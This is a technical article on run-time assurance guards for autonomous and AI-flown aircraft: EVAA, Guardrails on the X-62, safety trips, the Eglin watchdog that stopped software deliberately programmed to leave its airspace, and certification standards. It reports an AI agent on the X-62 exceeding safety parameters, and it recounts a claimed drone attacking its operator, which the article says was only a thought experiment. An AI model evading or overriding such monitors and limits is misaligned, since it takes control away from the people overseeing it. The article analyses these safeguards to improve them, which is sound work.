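NASA says the system's forced-landing performance matched or exceeded that of a human pilot keeping the drone in sight. It also says people inspected many of the results in the field, which provides firmer evidence than a flight model because a person at the site can judge fairly well whether a drone could land there. The performance claim covers only rural and wilderness areas, so it does not extend to the city flights for which NASA built its other contingency system.

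*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), NASA's paper on the project, reports that EVAA could resolve several simultaneous hazards in order of priority, in situations so complex that its performance "could exceed human capabilities". That is plausible for speed, since software can compare eight reports faster than a person can read them. The quality of its choices depends on the weights in its rules of behaviour. People have to judge whether those rules are right, because a simulator can confirm only that EVAA followed them.

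### Whether the HQ-90 flew with EVAA

The team had unpacked at least one HQ-90 at Armstrong by October 2020. In May 2021, the Aviation Week interviewers still expected flights later that year. Norris and Warwick reported in *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* that the final simulator tests were under way and that NASA would then fly EVAA on a pair of HQ-90s.

The pandemic "kept the team from completing flight tests", according to NASA's later account of the project, and the 2021 paper describes a move from flight to distributed simulators. Neither account mentions any flights with the HQ-90, though NASA's wording doesn't rule out a few partial ones. In March 2021 the project flew a different drone, an Alta 8, to collect data with a navigation unit from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to a NASA photo caption on nasa-img-viewer, but this was not a test of EVAA's monitors.

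So the most complete version of EVAA, with traffic, terrain and forced landing under one moral compass, has only simulator evidence from this project.

NASA still gave the software to several other agencies for possible use on civil and military aircraft, Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*. NASA also mentions interest from Alaska's bush pilots, who fly small aircraft in mountains and would gain most from the ground-avoidance monitor. In *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture’s (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface*, Brown, Skoog and colleagues plan displays that show an operator which escapes remain open, and simulator studies of whether people trust them appropriately. An operator who sees a drone turn towards a hillside may override the software when it is most needed, unless they know that the drone is avoiding an aeroplane.

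### EVAA as middleware on two helicopters

EVAA's next flights were on much larger aircraft. From March 2022 to October 2023 in Connecticut, NASA worked with Sikorsky and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to test automation for future air taxis. They used two Sikorsky helicopters, an S-76B and a Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot. Both carried pilots in these tests. Baccheschi and colleagues report 23 missions and 71.7 flight hours.

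The team called its version of EVAA the middleware because it sat between NASA's research software and Sikorsky's flight controls. That software included two programs that dealt with traffic. ACAS-Xr, a collision avoidance system for rotorcraft, issues urgent manoeuvres, while the Autonomous Operations Planner looks minutes ahead and offers the pilot new routes. In the final round, the crews flew 33 encounters with ACAS-Xr and 34 with the planner.

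In most encounters, the middleware also flew both helicopters along converging paths, timed to within 3 seconds, so that they would pass 0.1 or 0.2 nautical miles apart unless the program under test intervened. Pilots could not have repeated these encounters as precisely by hand. They flew only the low-speed encounters themselves.

With a few exceptions, the flights matched the earlier simulations. This is good evidence for the helicopter simulators, which used Sikorsky's own models of aircraft it had flown for years, but it does not validate the HQ-90 simulations, which modeled a different aircraft and autopilot.

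These flights provide almost no evidence about the moral compass, because only one of the hosted programs was active at a time and there were no competing requests to rank. Baccheschi and colleagues describe this arrangement as a step towards later research, and it was a sensible precaution with two helicopters on converging courses.

The campaign also included two tests of iGCAS. In the first, the S-76B descended towards Long Island Sound at 90 knots and a 7-degree angle, losing 1,100 feet per minute. In the second, it flew at a virtual wall 3,000 feet tall. Baccheschi and colleagues consider the demonstration accomplished. It shows that the monitor can run on a helicopter, but two tests provide little evidence of its reliability. Open water and a flat wall are also much simpler than a canyon.

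### Which software was the guard

On the helicopters, NASA's EVAA software went from being the trusted part to being the unverified function, and Sikorsky's flight control system was the run-time assurance guard. Sikorsky's system met the highest design assurance level, A, while NASA developed its own software to level D, the second lowest of five. If a NASA command reached one of the limits in Sikorsky's system, the aircraft went back to its trusted flight controls.

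This arrangement let NASA change its programs between flights without certifying them each time, which is the benefit run-time assurance is meant to provide. Baccheschi and colleagues recommend this arrangement to other projects. But because Sikorsky's guard and the pilots also protected the aircraft, the 71.7 hours of safe flying are evidence for them as much as for EVAA. EVAA would need far more rigorous development to protect an aircraft by itself.

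Three faults in the campaign show why:

| Fault | Main cause | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopters pitched 5 to 6 degrees up and down about every 5 seconds | The middleware tried to hold ground speed too tightly in wind | Added a new speed controller; pilots disconnected the automation a few times |
| Positions of the other helicopter arrived 10 to 45 seconds late, or not at all | An error in NASA's interface to the receiver | Took the position from the other helicopter's telemetry |
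| A first automatic approach did not level off at 30 feet as planned | The software misread the height that the navigation system supplied | The crew corrected it in flight; NASA raised the target to 100 feet |

The oscillation appeared in every round of tests, on both helicopters, and in the simulators. It was usually mild enough for the crews to accept. The new controller reduced it, but Baccheschi and colleagues estimate that tuning the controller for all conditions would have taken several more flight hours, which the project did not have. Skoog had advertised EVAA as easy to tailor to any vehicle. This was true of the research programs, which worked with Sikorsky's system without changes, but the part that turns requests into motion still had to suit the particular aircraft.

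The late position data would have been dangerous if a guard had had sole control of the aircraft. At 90 knots a helicopter covers 2 kilometres in 45 seconds, so the traffic program could have been avoiding a position the other aircraft had long since left. The receiver was sold for use on the ground, and nobody had verified that it met the standards for airborne use. An integrity manager should catch this kind of fault. Baccheschi and colleagues list better checks on the health of sensor data as future work, such as comparing data from different types of sensor.

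In the altitude fault, the software overestimated the helicopter's height. iGCAS compares the aircraft's height with a stored terrain map, so the same error would make it act too late, even if it predicted its escape maneuvers well.

In their August 2024 report, Baccheschi and colleagues propose running several safety monitors at once, including one that selects emergency landing sites. This would finally test in flight whether the moral compass chooses well when a moving aircraft and the ground threaten the drone together, as the HQ-90 was meant to do. They also want to repeat the encounters in ordinary airspace with unmanned aircraft that carry their own traffic sensors. It is unclear how far NASA had taken either plan by 2026.

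## Flight tests on the X-62 jet with pilots trying to break the limits

In flight tests on the X-62 in September 2024, a guard called Guardrails had to catch deliberate mistakes by the pilot, whereas the pilots on NASA's helicopters were there to catch mistakes by the software. The X-62 VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulation Test Aircraft) is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control software. Andrew Singletary, who heads the company 3Laws Robotics, developed Guardrails with three university researchers, and they published the results in March 2026.

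Singletary and colleagues wanted a guard that lets a pilot work right at a limit for minutes at a time. Auto GCAS takes over completely, which suits an emergency but interrupts whatever the pilot was doing. Guardrails instead takes control gradually as the aircraft nears the limit and returns it just as gradually.

### Mixing the pilot's command with the fallback's

Guardrails needs a model of the aircraft, a function h that measures how far the aircraft is inside its limits, and a fallback. It repeatedly simulates the fallback from the current state x over the next T seconds and takes the smallest margin it finds:

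**h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ T of h(φ_b(θ, x)) }**

Here φ_b(θ, x) is the state after θ seconds of the fallback. The function h_b is zero or more if the fallback has brought the aircraft to a condition it can hold indefinitely. On the X-62, that condition is a completed turn away from the fence. If h_I is zero or more, the state is recoverable.

Suppose the jet is descending through 20,000 feet towards a floor at 18,700 feet. The simulated fallback levels off at 19,700 feet and reaches no other limit. The margin h_I is then 1,000 feet, although the jet itself is still 1,300 feet above the floor.

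The guard turns this margin into a weight λ between 0 and 1 and sends the aircraft a weighted average of the two commands:

**u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_fallback, where λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I))**

The constant β sets how quickly the fallback's share fades with distance from the limit. Take β = 0.005 per foot as an illustration. The pilot is pushing the nose down with a load factor of 0.5 g, and the fallback calls for 1.5 g to pull up. (The load factor is lift divided by weight, so it is 1 g in level flight.)

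| Margin h_I | Weight λ | Load factor sent to the jet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 0.007 | 0.51 g |
| 200 ft | 0.37 | 0.87 g |
| 50 ft | 0.78 | 1.28 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 1.5 g |

Singletary and colleagues claim that Guardrails has no effect on handling away from the limits. λ never reaches zero with this formula, but at 1,000 feet the effect is too small for a pilot to notice.

The guard enforces several limits together by using whichever margin is smallest. The designer has to put altitude in feet and distance from the geofence on a common scale so they can be compared, and the choice of scale affects how early each limit starts to matter. For the geofence, the team converted distance into a normalised time to collision.

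### Why the fallback needs full control only at the limit

The safety guarantee does not depend on proving that the blends of pilot and fallback commands in the middle rows of the table are safe to fly, and nobody has proved it. While the margin h_I is above zero, a bad command cannot immediately break a limit, because h_I changes continuously and must pass through zero first. At zero, λ is 1 and the fallback flies alone. The guard has already simulated the fallback from that state and found that it stays within the limits, so the aircraft will too if it follows the simulated path.

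The proof therefore works for any sufficiently smooth curve that gives the fallback full control at zero margin and almost none far from the limit. It places very few restrictions on the incoming commands, so it holds however hard the pilot tries to break the limit. However, it does not establish how the jet handles 50 or 200 feet from the limit, and it does not allow for model error once the margin has reached zero.

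This design also reduces computing because Guardrails uses only the margin itself. The adjusting guards described in the Air Force Research Laboratory's tutorial also use how the margin changes with each part of the aircraft's state. When the margin comes from a simulation, calculating this usually requires simulating the effect of small changes in the state as well. For the X-62 model, which has eight state variables, that would add 64 equations to the original eight. The team had already flown the method on small quadrotors, one of which stopped from more than 100 km/h before reaching a virtual wall.

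### A level turn as the fallback

The fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to whichever side is shorter. It turns the jet away from the fence without taking it towards the floor or the ceiling. At bank angle φ and speed V, holding altitude takes a load factor n, and the turn has a radius R:

**n = 1/cos φ and R = V²/(g tan φ)**

In one test the guard banked the jet to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle needs 1/cos 75° = 3.9 g, just under the team's 4 g limit, which a level turn would reach at about 75.5 degrees. At 78 degrees a level turn needs 4.8 g, so a jet held to 4 g would sink about 80 metres in the first ten seconds.

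The steep bank makes the turn much tighter. At 200 metres per second, a speed chosen for illustration, the turn radius is 1.1 kilometres at 75 degrees of bank and 2.4 kilometres at 60. A jet flying straight at a fence needs at least that much space, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

### Fourteen attempts on the limits

The team flew 14 test points on five flights. Guardrails received the jet's state from a Lockheed Martin module on board and returned a load factor and a roll rate, which the jet's own software turned into movements of the control surfaces. Singletary and colleagues plot six of the tests:

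| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stopped at 4 g; the measured load went slightly over |
| Floor 18,700 ft, ceiling 22,700 ft | Pushed at the ceiling, then at the floor | The jet stayed between them but bobbed up and down near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then spent 25 seconds trying to roll into it | The jet turned parallel to the fence and stayed there |
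| Geofence and floor | Flew at the fence with the nose about 5 degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up to 3 g; the pilot took over after some 40 seconds |
| Geofence, floor and load factor | Attacked the fence, turned away, then came back at it nose down | The jet kept to the fence and floor; the guard capped the pilot's pull-up at 4 g |
| The same three | Attacked repeatedly for ten minutes | The jet kept to the fence and floor; the load went slightly over |

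The altitude test shows the intended behaviour best. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always had some control. When the pilot stopped trying to climb past the ceiling and lowered the nose, the predicted path moved away from the limit and λ quickly fell to zero.

The pilot and the guard shared control less near the fence. λ was close to 1 for the whole 25 seconds in which the pilot tried to roll towards the fence, so the guard had in practice taken over, though gradually. That was the right response to a pilot determined to cross, but it means the guard differed less from a switching guard than the word "blending" suggests.

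### Four problems behind a perfect score

Singletary and colleagues report a "100% success rate" on the test points and write that the guard kept the aircraft within every limit in every test. However, they acknowledge small violations in their discussion.

The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g in three of the six plotted tests. The guard enforces this limit without blending. It cuts the pilot's command to the permitted range and relies on the jet to match it. In the team's model, the load approaches the commanded value smoothly without passing it, but the real jet responds in a more complicated way. If it overshoots by 5% of the change, a pull from 1 g to a commanded 4 g peaks at 4.15 g. The team chose this method to keep the design simple, and suggests either a lower cap on the command or a better model with a limit on the measured load itself. A cap of 3.8 g would probably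 have been enough here. The overshoot was harmless because an F-16 can take far more than 4 g, but a limit set at the most the airframe can stand would leave no room for overshoot.

Changes in λ caused the bobbing. As the jet sank towards the floor, λ rose and the fallback pulled the jet up. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's push sent the jet down again. This is a slower and gentler form of the chattering that affects switching guards. The team could have reduced the bobbing by making the fallback stronger or giving it more weight near the limit, but chose not to because they wanted the pilot to keep real control there.

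The guard also became active too early, when the jet was still relatively far from the floor, which takes away usable airspace just as a nuisance intervention does. The team proposes adjusting the blending curve or improving the fallback. But adjusting the curve conflicts with the remedy for bobbing, at least while β is the only setting. Raising β makes the guard act later but weakens the fallback's influence closer to the floor, and lowering it does the opposite. For example, raising β from 0.005 to 0.02 cuts λ at 200 feet from 0.37 to 0.02.

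A stronger fallback could help with both. In a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, levelling off with a net upward pull of half a g takes about 490 metres of height. With 3 g it takes about 80 metres, so the guard could intervene much later. But the pilot would feel a harder pull, and one of the aims was to avoid abrupt changes.

The fourth problem was a rapid loss of speed in some tests. Guardrails commands roll and pull but not the throttle, and its model omits changes in airspeed. A hard turn creates a lot of drag, and a climb also reduces speed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Those would prevent the worst cases, but Guardrails would still not predict how much speed the jet would lose during the fallback maneuver. At 75 degrees of bank, the jet needs almost twice its level-flight stalling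 speed to hold altitude, so below that speed it cannot fly the level turn in the simulation.

Only the speed loss directly affects whether the fallback will work. The others are ordinary tuning problems, and none of them made the jet cross the fence or drop below the floor in the plotted tests.

### What the guarantee assumes about the aircraft

The theorem applies to the model, which treats the jet as a point. In the model, the jet's nose always points in the direction of flight, its roll and load respond with a simple lag, and there is no wind.

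Wind could matter most for a fence. A jet flying at 200 metres per second and banked at 75 degrees takes nearly nine seconds to turn 90 degrees, which brings it parallel to the fence. A 50-knot tailwind, which is not unusual at 20,000 feet, would push it about 220 metres towards the fence in that time. At 60 degrees of bank, the turn would take longer and the drift would be about 475 metres. The guard starts each simulation from the jet's actual position, so it accounts for drift that has already happened and gives the fallback more weight. It cannot increase that weight any further once λ reaches 1.

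The fallback also assumes the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. The published formula for the pull divides by cos φ, which is zero at 90 degrees and negative beyond. A jet upside down near the floor would first need another manoeuvre, such as rolling level.

Singletary and colleagues answer that engineers routinely design flight controls with simplified models, and that guards built on much cruder models have kept drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots safe. They cite theory showing that a safety guarantee for a simplified model can hold approximately for the full system. This defence is reasonable, but applying it to the X-62 requires a figure for how far the real jet can depart from the model, which the paper does not calculate. The load overshoots show that the departure is not always negligible.

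The flights supply some of the missing evidence. A pilot who tries to break the limits takes the jet repeatedly to the edge of the recoverable region, where an error in the model does the most harm, so each attempt is far more informative than an hour of ordinary flying. But there were only 14 test points, which alone would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The pilot also followed a plan and pushed in ways that come naturally to a pilot, through the altitude floor or across the geofence. A learned controller could reach a limit while flying slowly, inverted and turning all at once.

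### Extending Guardrails to AI agents

The paper's introduction mentions supervising both human pilots and AI controllers, but a human flew all the tests. In July 2025, 3Laws and the Test Pilot School began a program to apply Guardrails to AI agents. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reports that the first phase connected Guardrails to an AI pilot in simulation and kept the aircraft safe "even during unsafe maneuvers". Flight tests were still to come. The magazine lists Singletary among the contributors to that item, so it is not an independent assessment.

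These flight tests may have taken place in April 2026. Kohler's Air Force article *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a test program called HAVE HOLIDAYS, which put an outside company's AI agent on the X-62 and tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking user-set limits. A U.S. Air Force photo caption dates one of the missions to 29 April. The description fits the planned tests well, but the article doesn't name Guardrails or 3Laws and gives no results. For now, the public evidence for Guardrails with an AI in control comes from simulation.

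Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) had earlier simulated a similar combination in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*. They put an adjusting guard around a neural network trained to fly by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), and ran it on a detailed X-62 model built from flight-test data, with realistic time delays. Their guard also passed commands to the throttle, which the 2024 flights left out. It kept within the aircraft's constraints only after they tuned its parameters, so this result, too, depends on how well the simulated jet matches the real one.

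*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) is a safety analysis of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would bring one aircraft back into formation with another. An adjusting guard would enforce the geofence and prevent a collision, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. The plan also included testing the guard with a scripted controller, which is sensible because a script can repeat the same approach to a limit.

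### The guard on AI-flown X-62 flights

AI agents have flown the real X-62 since late 2022, with an older system called the safety trips protecting the jet. The Air Current reports that the trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. The Air Force Test Pilot School upgraded the jet's computers for machine learning in 2022 but left the trips unchanged.

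Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He still considers the protection so good that the school classed every AI flight test as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

The trips also speed up development. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers can change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours without running into airworthiness problems.

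In 2023 an AI agent in the X-62 fought practice dogfights against a piloted F-16 as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but never had to. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the agents would have broken a limit without supervision or how many automatic trips occurred.

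Later flights included the kind of flying a guard would have to handle. In autumn 2025, students at the school flew at least five agents trained to dodge simulated missiles, in a project called Have Remy. The crew took back control when an agent exceeded the safety parameters, or when the simulated missile hit or missed. Aerospace America describes a left turn in which one agent banked right and pushed, instead of banking left and pulling, and the negative g lifted the crew out of their seats. A more expected manoeuvre was to roll 180 degrees and pull.

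Guardrails as flown in 2024 would have interfered with both manoeuvres. A push into negative g goes below its lower load limit of 0.2 g, and its fallback assumes conditions that exclude inverted flight. To work with an agent like this, Guardrails would therefore need a new fallback, wider limits and a new source of commands. Otherwise it could prevent manoeuvres that the agent had been trained to fly.

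A blending guard would also let a test continue by holding the agent just inside a limit, whereas the trips in this work end the test and give the jet to a pilot. The amount of flying makes this worthwhile, as Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live target on eight X-62 flights. But constant corrections would contaminate the data on the agent's own flying, so engineers would need to record when λ was above zero and by how much.

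The Air Force is now moving AI agents to more ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot on board who can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The announcement does not mention an automatic guard. If the switch is the only protection, the pilot has to act as both monitor and fallback, and recognise an unusual manoeuvre as dangerous in time to take over.

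### An autopilot programmed to break out of its airspace

Eglin also hosted an experiment in which the software's mission conflicted with its flight rules. On 20 July 2023, operators launched an Osprey MK III, a seven-foot, 50-pound drone (King, 2025, *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*). They then handed control to autonomy software they had deliberately programmed to fly out of the permitted airspace.

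The guard was a watchdog in a program called TACE (Test of Autonomy in Complex Environments), which sits between the autonomy software and the drone's autopilot. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog disconnected the autonomy software and sent the drone to a safe point. King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* reports five flights over three days, totaling 2.7 hours. The Air Force's innovation arm, AFWERX, sponsored the work, the Air Force Research Laboratory prepared the aircraft, and the 413th Flight Test Squadron ran the tests.

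The autonomy software did what its programmers had told it to do and headed for the boundary, and separate software stopped it. The result would have been the same if the commands had come from a simple list of waypoints. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* misread the experiment as a test of whether an AI would obey its orders or the law, and concluded that "Its AI made the right decision," although the autonomy software did not choose to follow the rules.

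The confusion was understandable because in June, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that attacked its own operator for interfering with its mission. Sandboxx notes that he later called this a thought experiment and that the Air Force denied running such a simulation. The Eglin flights did take place, but they tested a safeguard against a deliberately planted fault, not whether a machine would obey its operator.

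They are useful evidence for that narrower purpose, because the software headed for the boundary on every attempt and the watchdog had to act each time. King does not report how many attempts there were or how close the drone came to the boundary. Like ICAROUS, the watchdog depends on the drone's autopilot to fly its fallback. Programmed breakouts also do not reproduce the difficulty of learned controllers, because nobody knows beforehand how a learned controller will approach the limit.

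TACE can also change what the autonomy software perceives, for example by adding things that are not there, so testers can provoke dangerous decisions without real danger. However, a fault in TACE could both feed the software false information and weaken the protection against its reaction, so a finished aircraft would be safer with those two functions separated.

Five days after the first Osprey flight, the laboratory flew machine-learned agents on the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a much larger uncrewed jet, also at Eglin. According to the laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, the three-hour flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". On the X-62, the last layer is a pilot in the cockpit who takes over after the guard disconnects an agent. The Valkyrie has no cockpit, so its guard must then either fly the jet itself or rely on a radio link to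 someone on the ground.

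## What certification would require of a guard, and how far the evidence reaches

To certify an aircraft with a guard, an authority would have to let the unverified function meet a lower design assurance level, or none, provided that the guard meets the level required for the hazard.

### The case for cheaper autopilots in light aircraft

NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the FAA made a detailed case for this trade in 2016. *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance for Small Aircraft*, an FAA report by Skoog and Hook (2019), developed it further. Both start from accident figures. From 2001 to 2010, US general aviation, which is mostly private flying, averaged more than 1,600 accidents and 550 deaths a year. Per mile travelled, people in these aircraft were about 11 times as likely to die as people in cars. The comparison is rough because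 it assumes an average speed of 100 mph and two people per aircraft.

Software has contributed to very few aircraft accidents. Skoog and Hook conclude that certification produces reliable software but not necessarily safe aircraft. They argue that its cost keeps useful equipment out of a fleet with an average age of nearly 40 years, and they cite an estimate that testing and checking can take half of an avionics software budget. The argument is reasonable, but software's good safety record may result from the rules they want to relax.

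Their design, the Outer Loop Integrity Verifier (OLIV), combines an off-the-shelf autopilot with a certified monitor and switch. The pilot is the fallback. The stated goal is modest, namely that adding OLIV should not make an existing aircraft less safe. Hook and colleagues outline the safety argument in four claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The pilot is responsible for the aircraft's safety | Training and a licence |
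| The autopilot works only under the pilot's authority | A certified switch that only the pilot can engage and can always disengage |
| The autopilot never flies in an unsafe region | A certified monitor, and proof of where the aircraft is controllable |
| The autopilot cannot take the aircraft into an unsafe region | A monitor that disconnects it early enough, and a pilot with the skill and time to recover |

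The fourth claim is the hardest to support, because a licence does not show that a pilot is paying attention, and the small-drone trial at Armstrong did not measure how much time a pilot needs. Pilots can also misjudge who is flying. In the F-16 tests of Auto GCAS, some pilots believed they had flown a recovery that the system had started just before they acted.

### How reaction time moves the boundary

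A case study by the University of Tulsa in the FAA report shows how to allow for the pilot's reaction time. It models an aircraft that can only roll and must not bank beyond 90 degrees. With bank angle φ, roll rate p and control input u,

**dφ/dt = p and dp/dt = u − 2p**

where u can be anything from −90 to 90 degrees per second squared. The term −2p represents the air's resistance to rolling, which limits a steady roll to 45 degrees per second. If a faulty autopilot is rolling the aircraft at that rate when the monitor disconnects it, the equations give these results:

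| Pilot's response | Further roll | Latest bank angle for disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Full opposite control at once | 6.9° | 83.1° |
| Full opposite control after 0.5 seconds | 15.5° | 74.5° |
| None | 22.5° | 67.5° |

Half a second gives a pilot who was looking at a map very little time to react. In this model, though, a slower reaction adds at most 7 more degrees, because the roll dies away by itself within about two seconds. A guard that disconnected at 67.5 degrees would satisfy the safety requirement even if the pilot never responded.

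A real aircraft would then be banked at 90 degrees, with almost no lift holding it up. After three seconds it would be falling at nearly 30 metres per second. The model leaves out height and pitch, so it demonstrates a method for setting the boundary but does not supply a boundary for a real aircraft.

The 2016 paper describes plans for tests on larger drones and light aircraft from late 2015. Hook and colleagues wanted the flights to show whether the equipment works and what it takes to convince airworthiness authorities. The FAA report includes a second case study, on a 1979 Cessna R182. Both publications leave a complete safety argument to later work.

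### ASTM F3269, the industry standard

The standards body ASTM first published F3269 in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), divides a guard into an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The unverified function is called the "complex function". A safety assessment of the aircraft sets the assurance level for every part of the guard.

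The 2017 edition used ground collision avoidance, which NASA and the Air Force had pioneered, as its worked example. It advised designers to keep the fallback simple and to minimise nuisance interventions, because these undermine users' confidence. Repeated interventions in one mission could be a sign that the unverified function was not working properly.

The 2021 edition broadened the standard:

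| | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified function | Software whose behaviour is hard to predict | Any software or hardware without accepted design assurance |
| What the monitor watches | The aircraft's state | The aircraft or one of its systems, the unverified function, or both |
| Monitor | A single safety monitor | One or more monitors that together make one choice |
| Human role | Focus on unmanned aircraft | A person can be the unverified function or the fallback |

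Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, say industry and certification authorities had asked for changes. The working group wanted more guidance on monitors, more examples, and requirements that allowed different designs. NASA's work on EVAA influenced the rules for guards with several monitors. The standard requires designers to set a clear order of priority among the monitors but lets them choose the order. A guard could therefore comply with a ranking that ignores likelihood, like the three labels in the EVAA slides. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to choose between monitors.

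### Coverage and timing

Coverage is the range of conditions in which the guard works. For each condition in which the unverified function will operate, the designer needs a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe and a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger that fallback. If either is missing, the designer must add it or prohibit operation in that condition.

In one encounter in the ICAROUS tests, a very slow drone could not avoid a Cirrus by changing its heading, the only manoeuvre available to it. Under the coverage rule, the designer would have to close this gap by letting the drone climb, descend or speed up, or by prohibiting such slow flight where fast aircraft might appear.

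ASTM's formal definition of coverage is looser than this. It combines the ranges of all the monitors, combines the ranges of all the fallbacks, and takes the overlap. Under a literal reading, a drone with only a geofence monitor and a fallback that only avoids traffic would count as covered, although the two address different hazards. Designers should check coverage separately for each hazard.

The 2017 edition breaks the time needed for a recovery into parts. Suppose a drone is flying at a fence at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared:

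| Part | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking the sensors | 0.2 s | 2 m |
| Monitor's decision and switching | 0.1 s | 1 m |
| Delay before the brakes act | 0.3 s | 3 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5 s | 25 m |
| Total | 5.6 s | 31 m |

The monitor must act at least 31 metres from the fence, plus any safety buffer. A distance that allowed only for braking would be 6 metres too short.

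The 2021 edition distinguishes this trigger threshold from the limit and counts any crossing of the limit as a failure of the guard. By that definition, the small load overshoots on the X-62 were failures if 4 g was the limit, but would be acceptable if the team had set the limit higher and used 4 g as the threshold.

The standard does not cover the integration of hardware and software, which designers must handle separately. It therefore does not address mistakes like the one NASA made at its vertiport in 2022, when the team installed part of ICAROUS incorrectly.

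### How much work a guard saves

A study for NASA, which the FAA helped to fund, compared the work needed to certify software with and without a guard. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, used an electric air taxi based on an Uber design. A highly automated controller would normally fly the aircraft, and the fallback was a simpler controller that relied on a highly trained pilot. They counted the software activities required:

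| Rules applied | Ordinary process | With a guard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft | 880 | 848 | 3.6% |
| Stricter rules for helicopters or vertical take-off aircraft | 1,024 | 983 | 4.0% |

Another 110 activities at the aircraft and system level were the same either way. These savings are small, and the count gives each activity equal weight, however long it takes. Peterson and colleagues also found that defining the monitor's boundaries would take substantial effort, and they recommended a separate study of its cost. That effort could easily outweigh a 4% saving.

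The larger benefit comes from updates. The team estimated that a guard could reduce the activities needed for an update by up to a factor of seven, because engineers would not have to verify the guard again. For example, if an ordinary update takes 350 activities and an update with a guard takes 50, each update saves 300. If defining the boundaries takes as much work as 600 activities, two updates would make up for it. A manufacturer that rarely changes its software would gain little.

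Another limitation of the air taxi example is that the companies hope to replace highly trained pilots with people who have little training and could not use the simpler controller safely. Peterson and colleagues suggest collecting data on the advanced controller while trained pilots are still on board, to help certify it later as the primary system. In that case, the guard would only postpone the difficult certification.

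The study concludes that both processes give the same level of confidence. But it compares that confidence qualitatively, because the existing process consists largely of prescribed activities with no measured safety result. The study shows that a guard can fit into the certification process, but not that the resulting aircraft would have the same accident rate.

### Shared failures and other objections

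A guard adds much less protection if the same fault can disable both it and the autopilot. Suppose the autopilot has a dangerous fault once in 10,000 flight hours, and the guard fails in one of every 100,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is

**10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour**

which meets the civil threshold for an extremely improbable failure. Now suppose that one in a hundred autopilot faults comes from a power failure that also disables the guard. The combined rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times higher, and improving the guard's software would not reduce it. The F-16 that lost its instruments and Auto GCAS together at Osan shows that this kind of failure happens.

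Skoog and Hook say that monitors must be independent of the autopilot and separated from it. F3269 also describes checking independent measurements against a model of how the aircraft moves. These measures help, but the independence and separation have to extend to power, sensors and wiring. A consistency check could miss interference that shifts the positions reported by two GPS receivers by the same amount. Separate hardware would not help if the engineers misunderstood the same requirement when they designed both the monitor and the autopilot.

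Another objection is that a monitor detects only the hazards its designers thought of. A monitor for terrain and traffic will not detect ice on the wings. The standard addresses this by restricting flight to conditions that the guard covers, but designers cannot identify a gap in coverage for a hazard they never considered. Hook and colleagues recommend evidence about the autopilot itself, which would offer partial protection.

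A trusted fallback can also be expensive. It costs least when the aircraft already has one, such as a pilot or an earlier, certified version of the control software. Peterson and colleagues suggest using the earlier software when a company wants to release frequent updates. Small drones often have neither fallback, and certifying an autopilot to steer or land them would bring back much of the cost the guard was supposed to remove.

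### How little failure-free testing proves

If a guard has a probability p of failing in each trial, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The approximation works well when n is large. The exact formula gives these bounds:

| Trials without a failure | Example | Upper bound on the failure rate |
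|---|---|---|
| 2 | Safeguard's live motor cuts | 78% |
| 14 | X-62 test points | 19% |
| 1,600 | F-16 test recoveries, if all succeeded | 0.19% |
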